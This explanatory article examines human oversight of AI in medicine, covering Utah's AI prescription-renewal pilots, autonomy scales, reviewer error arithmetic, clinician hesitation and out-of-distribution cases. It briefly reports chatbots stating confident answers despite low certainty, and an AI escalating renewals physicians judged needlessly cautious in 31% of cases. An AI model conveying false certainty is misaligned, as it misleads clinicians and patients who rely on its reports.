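# Human oversight of autonomous AI decisions: how it works in medicine and how it weakens as automation scales

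## What it means for a person to oversee an AI decision system

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can check, correct or stop what the system does. Hospitals, insurers and software firms rely on it to catch the AI's mistakes. Regulators rely on it too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with measures that let people monitor them and intervene. The term covers very different amounts of human involvement, from a doctor who signs every order to, in a looser sense, one who reads a sample of last month's orders.

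### One prescription, three arrangements

When a person with high blood pressure is about to run out of lisinopril, a common drug for the condition, a doctor or another licensed prescriber ordinarily decides whether they should keep taking it. Since January 2026, Utah, which can waive some of its laws for AI trials, has let a chatbot from the company Doctronic do part of that work.

AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how patients confirm who they are and answer questions about the drug and their medical history, while the system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the AI to cover the dose, the condition the drug treats, whether it works, side effects, interactions, allergies, recent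 illness and any laboratory tests that were due. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. If the case falls outside the guidelines or the information conflicts, the AI must pass the patient to a physician.

The agreement has three phases, which differ in who decides. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each prescription after it goes out. After that, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

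Phase One is usually called *human in the loop*, because a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. For example, the AI proposes renewing a lisinopril prescription and the physician decides. In Phase Two the *human is on the loop*, so the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. The physician can still call the patient and stop the drug, but the patient may have been taking it for days. With the *human out of the loop*, the AI decides and acts and nobody reviews the case. Phase Three is a mixture. A physician monitors the system through the monthly sample, but for at least nine patients in ten no doctor looks at the renewal unless the patient, the pharmacist or the AI's escalation rules bring one in.

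AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, places these three arrangements on a single scale from more oversight to less. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue in *Let Me Take Over* that a person's presence is the wrong thing to measure, though a scale like AMIA's, while handy, can suggest otherwise. They argue that a person who must approve every step can become a bottleneck, and may lack the information or the options to change anything. A person who supervises from a distance has to keep track of the system and its surroundings, and will intervene too rarely if they trust the system too much and too often if they trust it too little. They also argue that control requires that an action trace back to someone who knew about it and accepted responsibility.

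Utah's pilots show that a clinician can be named on a prescription without controlling the decision to prescribe. The Doctronic agreement protects a provider from discipline when their only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and they never deal with the patient. In a second Utah pilot, software from Nolla Health chooses acne creams for new patients, and each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Patients can't tell from the name whether anyone reviewed the prescription.

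The public argument over Doctronic was confused about what counts as human oversight. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reported that Utah was letting AI renew prescriptions "without human oversight". Eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program, warning that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answered that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the program already met the standard of care. That was a fair description of Phase One, but it did not answer the objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) stated that objection more exactly when it opposed letting an AI approve renewals without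 *contemporaneous* physician review. The disagreement is about when a physician reviews the AI's decisions and how many of them the physician reviews.

### Where case-by-case approval ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) offers a finer scale, a "clinical autonomy gradient" with five levels. The level names come from the paper, but the lisinopril examples are only illustrations.

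| Level | Lisinopril example |
|---|---|
| A0, informational support | The AI shows the physician recent blood pressure readings and the guideline on follow-up tests |
| A1, advisory decision support | The AI suggests a renewal; the physician writes the order |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | The AI fills in the order, which goes nowhere until the physician approves it |
| A3, bounded delegated action | The AI sends the order to the pharmacy if the case fits preset limits |
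| A4, adaptive autonomous management | The AI follows the patient for months and changes drug or dose as the readings change |

At A2, the AI can prepare an action that is ready to run, but a person must give explicit, informed authorization for that particular case before release. At A3, the action runs without that authorization. Liu and Liu call the point between A2 and A3, where case-by-case approval ends, the delegation boundary. At a lower boundary, between A1 and A2, the AI's output changes from advice to an order that a single click can release.

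The level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so the same software can be at different levels. Doctronic's system is at A2 in Phase One and at A3 from Phase Two on, with no change to the model. Nolla's system makes the same move sooner. A physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after the fact, and then spot-checks at least 10% a month. A third pilot, from August AI, also begins with prior review of refills and later moves to retroactive review, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

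Other papers also treat the move from advice to action as the important step. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* calls Level 3, where advisory support turns into delegated execution, the critical transition. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, treats drafting a set of orders and placing an order as different degrees of agency, and holds that human oversight matters most before an action that is irreversible or has serious consequences.

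These scales are proposals, and Liu and Liu want independent tests of whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. Such scales also describe who holds authority, not whether the check works. A doctor who approves two hundred renewals in an hour might still appear on paper as an A2 safeguard. Liu and Liu use the word "informed" to exclude such cases, but somebody has to find out whether the approvals are informed, and counting errors helps.

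### What there is to count

An *AI error* is an output that is wrong by some standard other than the reviewer's opinion, such as a prescription renewal for a patient the drug is harming. An *override* is a reviewer's decision, right or wrong, to block or replace the AI's output.

An *out-of-distribution case* differs in kind from the data on which developers trained and tested the AI. For example, a tool for biopsies of the large bowel might be given a slide of tissue from the small bowel. The AI may still get such a case right by luck, but its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it has. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) write in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that a system would ideally report high uncertainty on unfamiliar input, but neural networks are known for being overconfident.

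*Hesitation* means that a decision-maker in doubt pauses to seek more information or help before acting. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News the example of a patient who comes in for a prescription renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, so the clinician stops to work out whether the drug is the cause. Sometimes the missing information is a physical measurement. Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication for pharmacists, published the complaint that Doctronic's system can't take the blood pressure of someone who asks for more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can.

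### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose an AI handles N cases and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every output, catches a share s of the wrong ones, and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct ones. Two groups of errors are left: the AI's errors that the reviewer missed, Ne(1−s), and the errors that the reviewer introduced, N(1−e)f. Together:

**errors after review = N[e(1−s) + (1−e)f]**

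As an illustration, with numbers not measured in a clinic, suppose an AI makes N = 10,000 decisions with an error rate of e = 5%, and a human reviewer corrects s = 60% of the errors but wrongly changes f = 2% of the correct outputs. The AI makes 500 errors, of which the reviewer corrects 300 and misses 200. The reviewer also introduces 190 new errors among the 9,500 correct outputs, so review reduces the total from 500 errors to 390.

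That is a smaller gain than most people would guess from a reviewer who catches most mistakes and leaves 98% of good answers alone. Good answers outnumber bad ones by nineteen to one, so even a low rate of false alarms affects many of them. Review reduces total errors only if es is greater than (1−e)f. If the AI's error rate (e) is 5% and the reviewer catches 60% of errors (s), the share of good answers the reviewer wrongly changes (f) has to stay below about 3.2%. That limit falls as the AI's errors become rarer.

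The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output then gets the right answer, which is reasonable when the choice is whether to renew but less so when it is among ten doses. It also assumes that somebody reviews every case before the output takes effect. For the renewals that Phase Three leaves unsampled, s and f are both zero and every AI error goes uncorrected. Finally, it gives all errors the same weight, so a reviewer who stops five dangerous renewals but adds a hundred needless phone calls makes the count worse, though that reviewer is probably still worth having. Utah separately grades the risk of each disagreement between AI and clinician. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* put the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

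In practice, e, s and f are hard to observe, and a hospital or regulator usually has the rate of agreement instead. In Utah, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the published data. The system escalated the other 28% to a physician, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* also reports. Physicians found the caution justified in 69% of the escalated cases and excessive in 31%.

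Physicians who reject about 9% of an AI's recommendations may be reducing errors or adding to them. For example, again with invented numbers, if 100 of 1,000 recommended renewals are wrong, and the physicians catch 70 and needlessly block 18 good ones, they disagree with the AI 88 times and cut the errors from 100 to 48. If only 20 are wrong, and the physicians catch 12 and needlessly block 78 good ones, they disagree 90 times and raise the errors from 20 to 86. The 91% they accept may also include wrong renewals that they approve out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Finding out whether review helps requires an outside standard, such as what later happened to the patients, or a panel that judges the cases without knowing what the AI or the physician chose.

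### Two tests of success

Even if that standard exists, "the oversight works" could mean either that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the person would have done unaided.

A system can pass either test and fail the other. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, review reduces errors from 500 to 390, so the clinicians and the AI together do better than the AI alone. But if the same clinicians would have made 300 errors working without the AI, patients were better off before it was installed. In that case the AI shouldn't be in use, even though reviewing its decisions prevents errors.

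In another example, the reviewer is less accurate and unaided clinicians are worse still. The AI again makes 500 errors, but the reviewer catches only 30% of them and wrongly overturns 4% of the correct outputs. That leaves 350 missed errors and adds 380 new ones, for a total of 730. Unaided clinicians would have made 1,000 errors, so patients benefit from the AI and the pair passes the unaided-person test. But patients would benefit more from the AI without the reviewer, since it would make only 500 errors.

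Comparing a person and an AI working together with the AI alone helps decide whether to keep the reviewer, while comparing them with the unaided person helps decide whether to bring in the AI. People who argue about oversight often have only one of these comparisons in mind. A hospital that adds a tool without replacing anything will naturally ask whether its doctors got worse. A company that wants to move from Phase One to Phase Two needs to know what the physicians' approval was adding.

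Studies more often compare clinicians using AI with unaided clinicians than with the AI alone. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare, published between 2015 and October 2025. Of the 88 studies on diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of those 67 also reported how the AI performed alone. The review counts 121 of the 140 studies as positive, but each study defined its own outcomes, which included speed and user acceptance, and the settings were often controlled. The 86% success rate is therefore weak evidence that a human reviewer improves on the AI. Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can help clinicians but that full complementarity, where the pair outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone, is uncommon. Jia and colleagues are more pessimistic. They find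 little evidence that keeping a clinician in the loop for every decision improves overall performance, and conclude that AI should handle some cases alone and clinicians should handle others without it.

The unaided-person test also has a weakness, because its result depends on which person the AI is compared with. Doctronic argues in its proposal to Utah, attached to the agreement, that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no clinical interaction. An AI that asks about side effects every time might compare well with a doctor who clicks "renew" between appointments. The licensing board and ACP have in mind a doctor who treats the request as a chance to catch a worsening condition. Both kinds of renewal happen, and the agreement's Phase One measures (the AI's approval rate, its concordance with the reviewing physician, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy) don't compare the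 AI with either.

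## How a clinician's hesitation stops a wrong decision

Hesitation works as a safeguard when it turns a doctor's vague sense that something is off into a specific check, because the result can change the decision. Two doctors with the same training may receive the same renewal request. If one clicks "renew" between appointments and the other catches a worsening condition, it is often because the second doctor paused before approving the request.

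### From a cue to a changed decision

Suppose a patient asks for another three months of lisinopril and mentions that her lips swelled last week. Lisinopril can, rarely, cause a dangerous swelling of the face and throat. Her remark is a cue, a detail that doesn't fit a routine renewal. The doctor feels uneasy, perhaps before she can say why, and stops filling in the form. She then does something she would otherwise have skipped, such as asking whether the patient's tongue swelled too, ordering a test, calling an allergist, or refusing the renewal and choosing a different drug.

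Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) describe the middle of this sequence in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*. Clinicians may notice doubt as a "pit" in the stomach or a feeling that something is not right. They report "perking up" (watching the case more closely) and "stepping back" (working through the problem deliberately).

The sequence can break at any step. If nobody asks about new symptoms, the doctor may get no cue. A doctor on her fortieth uneventful renewal may hear about the lips and feel no unease. If she does feel uneasy, she may have only two minutes left. And if she stops but has no question to ask and nobody to ring, she will probably approve the same renewal a little later.

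A pause can do several things, and it can do one without the others. It can give a missing fact time to arrive, as when a pharmacy holds a prescription overnight and a laboratory result comes in the next morning. It can let the clinician gather information, and asking about the tongue takes only ten seconds. It can also bring in other people. Hunton and colleagues describe how clinicians facing a problem outside their expertise "borrow comfort" from colleagues, which in practice means checking their reasoning and treatment plan against someone else's.

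Finally, when a clinician pauses to decide, someone is answerable for the decision. A doctor who renews the drug after hearing about the swelling has made a choice she can later be asked to explain. A clinician whose name goes on a Doctronic prescription without any contact with the patient has had no such pause. Software can hold an order, request a test or alert a colleague, but patients seem to want a person to be answerable. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 prostate cancer patients at a Belgian university hospital and interviewed 16. One interviewee insisted that "there has to be a physician behind it". Of the 28 survey respondents who were unsure about AI diagnosis or didn't want it, 48% rated accountability for errors as a high concern.

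### What experts do when they slow down

Carol-anne Moulton of Toronto's University Health Network and her colleagues argued in *Slowing down when you should* (2007) that experts do most of their work automatically and that a critical part of their skill is knowing when to switch to effortful thinking. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, a study of chess players, illustrates the argument with an example from surgery. Experienced surgeons can perform a standard operation while listening to music or chatting with the team. If they then find that the patient's anatomy is abnormal, their automatic routine no longer fits. They may have to decide quickly, because the first step commits them to the ones that follow.

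Moulton, Regehr and their co-authors studied this switch in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010). They interviewed 28 surgeons for an hour each and watched five surgeons who operate on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, over 29 operations and 147 hours. A companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), also reports interviews with 28 surgeons and examines what triggers the switch.

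These studies describe how surgeons slow down, but they don't measure how many complications this prevents. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgment, so they had no ordinary or poor decision-makers for comparison. Surgeons with worse results may slow down just as often, but at the wrong moments. In *Contextualizing the Use of Heuristics and Biases*, Leung and Moulton (2010) looked at cases where surgeons kept to a mental shortcut when they should have slowed down. They point out that such shortcuts usually lead to appropriate judgments, and do so faster than analysis, which helps explain why surgeons have trouble noticing when one is wrong.

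*The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* extended the work to radiologists seeing outpatients. It identified four forms of slowing down, called shifting, checking, searching and focusing. Most were responses to something unplanned, when an image showed something unexpected or unfamiliar, an image lacked something the radiologist had expected to see, or the patient made a remark. Nothing the radiologists had identified before the consultation triggered a slowdown.

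If a clinician's doubt comes mostly from the images and the patient, someone reviewing an AI's decision who sees only its summary and recommendation is missing most of the information that would have made them stop.

A *diagnostic time-out* is a planned pause, meant to work without a cue, in which clinicians ask what else could explain the findings before they settle on a diagnosis. *The medical pause* uses theories of reasoning to argue for pausing. It describes three levels of control: automatic skill for routine tasks, rules for fairly familiar ones, and knowledge for atypical or new problems. A surgical time-out checklist belongs to the middle level, so a team can complete it properly, confirming the patient's name and allergies, without ever asking whether the diagnosis is wrong. The theory explains why a pause should help, but it gives no estimate of how many diagnoses a time-out would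 correct. A scheduled pause also takes time in every case, including those where nothing was wrong.

### A warning system that reads nurses' worry

Gut feeling is difficult to test in a trial because researchers can't randomly assign nurses to be worried. But a group led by Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University found a way to test what happens when the rest of the team can see a nurse's worry.

The CONCERN system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) infers nurses' worry from records they already keep. Earlier tools, such as the Dutch Early Nurse Worry Indicator Score, added to their paperwork. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) explains that the model tracks how often nurses take measurements and whether they do so at unusual hours. It also counts the comments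 they attach, the notes they write and the scheduled drugs they withhold. The model uses how often nurses record vital signs, not the values.

The comments on blood oxygen show why this can work. A nurse may keep turning up a patient's supplemental oxygen so that the reading stays normal. A system that uses only the reading would classify the patient as stable, but the nurse knows the patient is getting worse and often adds a comment to tell the physician. Rossetti and colleagues used records from two hospitals to compare CONCERN with two standard scores calculated from vital signs. A high CONCERN score 48 hours before an event, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, was about as informative as a high vital-sign score 6 hours before it.

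Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, then tested the system in four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States, for a year at each health system. They randomly assigned 37 units to display the score and 37 to usual care, and analyzed 60,893 hospital stays. On the CONCERN units, nurses and prescribers saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, updated hourly. The icon didn't interrupt anyone, and the hospitals' rules for escalating care were the same in both groups.

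| Outcome | CONCERN units (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death as the first bad event | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis as the first bad event | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned intensive care transfer as the first bad event | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Mean length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

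Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly. NEJM Journal Watch, summarizing the published trial, reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% versus 0.95%, or one fewer death per 250 patients.

That is a very large effect for a colored icon, and the way deaths were counted could explain part of it. The preprint counts a death only when it was the patient's first bad event, so it apparently leaves out patients who went to intensive care and died there. More patients on the CONCERN units went to intensive care. A rough calculation from the adjusted ratios gives about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 extra transfers, so the counting method could explain the whole effect only if nearly all of those extra patients died.

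Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, cite a correction to the published trial that shrinks the reduction in length of stay to about 4% (a ratio of 0.96). They still describe a lower adjusted risk of death. Their own review pooled trials of other systems that predict deterioration with statistical models, and found an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, which includes both a large benefit and a large harm. They suggest that an accurate prediction may fail to help when nobody is clearly responsible for acting on it, or when it arrives after clinicians have recognized the problem.

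Because nurses in both groups could worry and call for help, the trial tells us little about whether worry is accurate in general. It tells us more about the third function of a pause, bringing in other people. The AI system in the trial also depends on human hesitation. Rossetti said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that CONCERN "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses’ data inputs". If a device took over the charting and measured every patient every five minutes, an extra reading at 3 a.m. would no longer mean that a nurse was worried.

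### When a pause is worth its cost

A clinician can't stop over every decision, so it helps to write down the trade-off. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong as it stands, and p′ the chance that it will still be wrong after a pause. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of the delay, measured in the same units. A pause is worthwhile when

**(p − p′)L > c**

Suppose a clinician's decision has a 10% chance of being wrong, and phoning a specialist would cut that to 4%. If an error does 100 units of harm and the delay does 2, the call prevents 0.06 × 100 = 6 units of harm on average. Since 6 is more than 2, the clinician should pause to make the call.

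If a decision has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the same call would cut that chance to 0.4%. This reduces the expected loss by 0.006 × 100 = 0.6, which is less than 2, so the clinician should go ahead without calling. The call removes 60% of the errors in both examples, but in the second there are too few errors to justify it. With these numbers, the call is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above about 3.3%.

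That threshold depends on the stakes. If the loss is 500 instead of 100, the 1% case is worth a pause too, because the call now saves 3. Delay can also be so harmful that almost no pause is justified. *The medical pause* gives the example of a patient in ventricular fibrillation, whose heart has stopped pumping. An experienced emergency physician goes straight to chest compressions and defibrillation.

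If p′ equals p, the left side is zero and the pause takes time without any benefit. This happens when a clinician stops, rereads the same screen and learns nothing, as may be the case with many compulsory confirmation boxes.

### How doubt goes wrong

The rule depends on the actual chance of error, but the clinician has only a feeling about it. *Calibration* is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. Hunton and colleagues cite earlier work in which clinicians were generally accurate at recognizing problems at or beyond the limits of their expertise. They also warn that clinicians tend to consult AI about complex or ill-defined problems, the kind for which they should trust their self-assessment least.

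Hesitation helps overall only if the clinician pauses on enough risky cases without pausing on too many safe ones. Imagine 1,000 decisions, 50 of them like the risky example above and 950 like the safe one. Each pause on a risky case does 6 units of good and 2 of harm, for a net gain of 4. Each pause on a safe case does 0.6 units of good and 2 of harm, for a net loss of 1.4. A clinician who pauses on 35 of the risky cases and 50 of the safe ones produces a net gain of 70. If she pauses on the same 35 and on 150 safe ones, the result is a net loss of 70. Pausing on all 1,000 produces a net loss of 1,130. In this example, a clinician who pauses on 35 risky cases does more harm than good once she also pauses on more than 100 safe ones.

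Delay also hurts patients directly. Rossetti and colleagues note in their trial report that mortality rises when hospitals are slow to escalate care. On a ward, the delay may come from a nurse wondering whether a patient is sick enough to justify waking a doctor. CONCERN seems to shorten that hesitation, which is consistent with the extra intensive care transfers. Undertreatment is harder to notice. If a doctor refuses to renew lisinopril over a harmless symptom and nobody prescribes a replacement, the patient's blood pressure goes untreated. A stroke a year later is unlikely to be traced back to the refusal.

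A doctor who disagrees with an AI may also doubt herself instead of the AI, even when she is right. In one experiment on heart sounds, physicians' confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI. If a doctor has the right answer but abandons it during the pause, p′ is higher than p, and she would have done better not to pause.

### Software that always answers

Koshmanova and colleagues also interviewed 11 physicians involved in prostate cancer care, seven of whom had used AI in their practice. One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn’t know". A physician might remain uncertain about an ambiguous scan or keep several possibilities open. The radiologist meant that the software instead gives an answer that looks as definite as it would for an easy scan. A second radiologist expected AI to find nearly every cancer but also highlight many things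 that aren't cancer.

The physicians wanted help in the gray zones, where they were unsure, but they trusted the AI's output least in those cases. Eleven interviews can't establish how most diagnostic software behaves, and some systems do hold back. Doctronic's passes some prescription renewals to a physician, and engineers can build pauses into AI agents. Still, the complaint identifies a real loss, because a colleague's "I'm not sure" prompts a reviewer to question a decision, and without that cue the reviewer has to generate all the doubt alone.

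Chatbots built on large language models may make this worse. Hunton and colleagues describe a trainee emergency doctor who sees a young patient with several weeks of recurring fevers, migrating joint pains, and a rash that comes and goes. She has never seen a similar case, so she asks a chatbot. The model may state its answer confidently even when its internal certainty is low, and she has no way to see that. In the terms of the rule, her sense of p has dropped while p itself may be unchanged. Hunton and colleagues call this a false resolution of uncertainty and worry that it dulls the "perking up" that would have led her to seek help. They base this on earlier research into how clinicians handle doubt and did not measure the effect.

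They also point out that the conversation is private. If the trainee had taken the case to her supervisor, a raised eyebrow or a follow-up question might have made her stop again. They write that a chatbot rarely challenges its user's reasoning.

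## How clinicians recognise cases the AI was not built for

When a hospital uses an AI on an out-of-distribution case, meaning one unlike its training data, the AI's good record on other patients is poor evidence that its answer is right, and a clinician who notices the mismatch may be the only check left. Sometimes only one patient is unusual. At other times the hospital's patients as a whole differ from the training data, which statisticians call *distribution shift*. This can happen when a hospital buys a tool developed at another, or gradually over years at the same hospital.

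### Four ways to fall outside the training data

Some cases involve a **disease or device that is new** to the AI. A chest X-ray model trained only on images from before 2020 had no category for Covid-19, so it could only sort an infected lung into one of its existing categories. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (2026), a review of the barriers to medical AI, describes how imaging software may leave out a lesion of unknown appearance, flag it without a diagnosis, or misdiagnose it if required to give an opinion. New equipment can also make an old disease look unfamiliar. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) lists dependence on the slide scanner among the barriers to routine use of Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer in digital images of prostate biopsies.

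In an **unfamiliar patient group**, a common disease may look different from the training examples. Inflammation that looks red on pale skin may look purple or brown on dark skin. Hekler and Buettner report that the performance of Google's tool for skin lesions differs between skin colors.

**Changed prevalence** means that each patient looks familiar but a different share of them are ill. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, shows what this does to an alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, at four US health systems. At Oregon Health & Science University, at the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model caught 60% of the patients who developed sepsis and correctly stayed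 quiet for 88% of the others. About 6.4% of the patients they analyzed there had sepsis. For 10,000 such patients:

- 640 have sepsis, and the alarm sounds for 384 of them.
- 9,360 don't, and the alarm sounds for about 1,120 of them.

So about one alarm in four is real. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% of the analyzed patients had sepsis. If the alarm worked as well there as in Oregon, every 10,000 patients would produce 108 true alarms and about 1,180 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve would be real. A doctor who had learned in Oregon how much to trust the alarm would trust it too much in Cleveland.

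About one alarm in five was real at MetroHealth, because the model separated the sick from the well better there. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few.

Missing or corrupted input can make an ordinary patient look unusual or hide a patient's unusual features. A blurred photograph of a retina is an out-of-distribution case even if the retina is healthy. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was accurate in validation studies, but Hekler and Buettner report that poor image quality and poor internet connections caused problems when clinics began using it.

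Several of these differences often occur together. The review of barriers gives the example of a model trained only on scans from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large cancer center. In a community hospital, the scanners, contrast agents, patients and prevalence of disease may all differ.

### What the clinician has to go on

A clinician can see, hear and ask about things that never reach the model, and the model has some of its information only because a clinician wrote it down. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, discuss a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed attending physicians on real emergency cases. Even the "limited information" the model had from the patient's arrival consisted of notes physicians had written.

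They also cite an experiment with no clinician involved. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old) identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written scenarios. When 1,298 members of the public took part and had to describe the problem in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%, and people using a model did no better than people without one.

Clinicians also know how their own hospital works. If the surgeons on a ward give everyone antibiotics before an operation, the nurses know that an antibiotic order there isn't a sign of infection. A model trained elsewhere to treat antibiotics as a warning sign may raise the alarm for half the ward. IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment reached hundreds of hospitals before it was discontinued in 2022. Hekler and Buettner attribute its failure partly to the influence of a single institution on its training and a poor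 fit with local practice elsewhere.

Finally, a clinician can ask what could have caused a finding. Suppose an X-ray model reports a small round nodule in the lung. The radiologist sees that it lies exactly where a nurse would stick a heart-monitor electrode, and that the "nodule" has a metal stud in the middle. She can recognise the mistake without having seen this AI make it before, because she knows how an electrode makes a shadow. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), a study of software that looks for bleeding in the brain, also describes the false alarms as often easy for human readers to dismiss.

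A weakness of the causal check is that true patterns can also look wrong. A reviewer who rejects every answer that doesn't make sense to her will reject some correct ones, including ones where the AI has found something people tend to miss.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Many models calculate their confidence without any measure of how far the patient is from the training data. Suppose developers use records of adults to build a model that estimates the chance of severe illness from the breathing rate r, in breaths per minute:

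**chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25(r − 24)))**

In this invented example, the model gives an adult breathing 24 times a minute a 50% chance and one breathing 32 times a minute an 88% chance. If someone enters a healthy newborn breathing 45 times a minute, which is normal at that age, the model gives 99.5%. The model is more confident about this baby than about nearly any adult, though its training data included no babies. Its confidence depends only on how far the patient's breathing rate is from the dividing line at 24, and a patient from outside the training data can be very far from that line.

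According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, most models learn only an approximation of the true relation between findings and disease, and that approximation fits the data they were trained on. When the mix of inputs changes, the best approximation changes too, even if the true relation stays the same. The breathing formula may be a decent approximation for adults.

When a model picks from a fixed list, its probabilities for the options must add up to 100%, even if the patient has something that isn't on the list. If the options are pneumonia, tuberculosis and a normal lung, a scan that looks slightly more like tuberculosis than the other two can end up with a high probability of tuberculosis.

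Language models produce confident text in a different way, but the result can look much the same to a doctor. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, said his team had watched models give fluent recommendations for patients whose context they had never trained on, with the same numeric confidence score as for a textbook case. The article is an interview and includes no measured rate. Developers can add software that estimates how unfamiliar an input is, but without it, the confidence score doesn't help the clinician recognise such cases.

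### Do people do better on unfamiliar cases?

A human reviewer should be most useful on unfamiliar cases if the AI gets worse on them and people don't. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this with crowdworkers in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They pointed out that earlier experiments drew the test cases at random from the same data as the training cases, which favours the AI. They also included cases that differed from the training data, for instance by training a model on older defendants and testing it on younger ones.

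Two of their three tasks asked whether a defendant would offend again or break the terms of release. The third asked for a person's profession based on a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants, and each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when people and the AI worked separately.

| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
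|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR data) | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Defendants (COMPAS data) | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Professions | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

The AI was no longer more accurate than people on unfamiliar defendants, mostly because its accuracy fell sharply, though people's accuracy fell too. Both were right around 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question, which would be too low to be much use to a judge.

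Other participants had help from the AI. On familiar cases, they did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, they sometimes did slightly better than the AI alone in predictions about defendants, though never by a statistically significant margin, and they still did worse in predictions about professions. Liu and colleagues had hoped that people and AI together would do better than either one alone, but they did not find this.

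They found some sign that people notice when a case is unfamiliar to the AI. In the task about defendants, participants agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases, and in particular accepted fewer of its mistakes. In the task about professions, they agreed with it slightly more often on unfamiliar cases. Chiang and Yin, also in 2021, found that people relied on a model more on unfamiliar cases even though it was less accurate on them, a result that *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) calls surprising.

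These results may be consistent with each other. Liu and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar biographies were too short for people to be sure of the profession, so they relied on the AI. If so, a case the AI was not built for is often hard for the person too, and people who are unsure rely on whatever help is available. A doctor may therefore trust the AI more when she doesn't understand a patient's case well.

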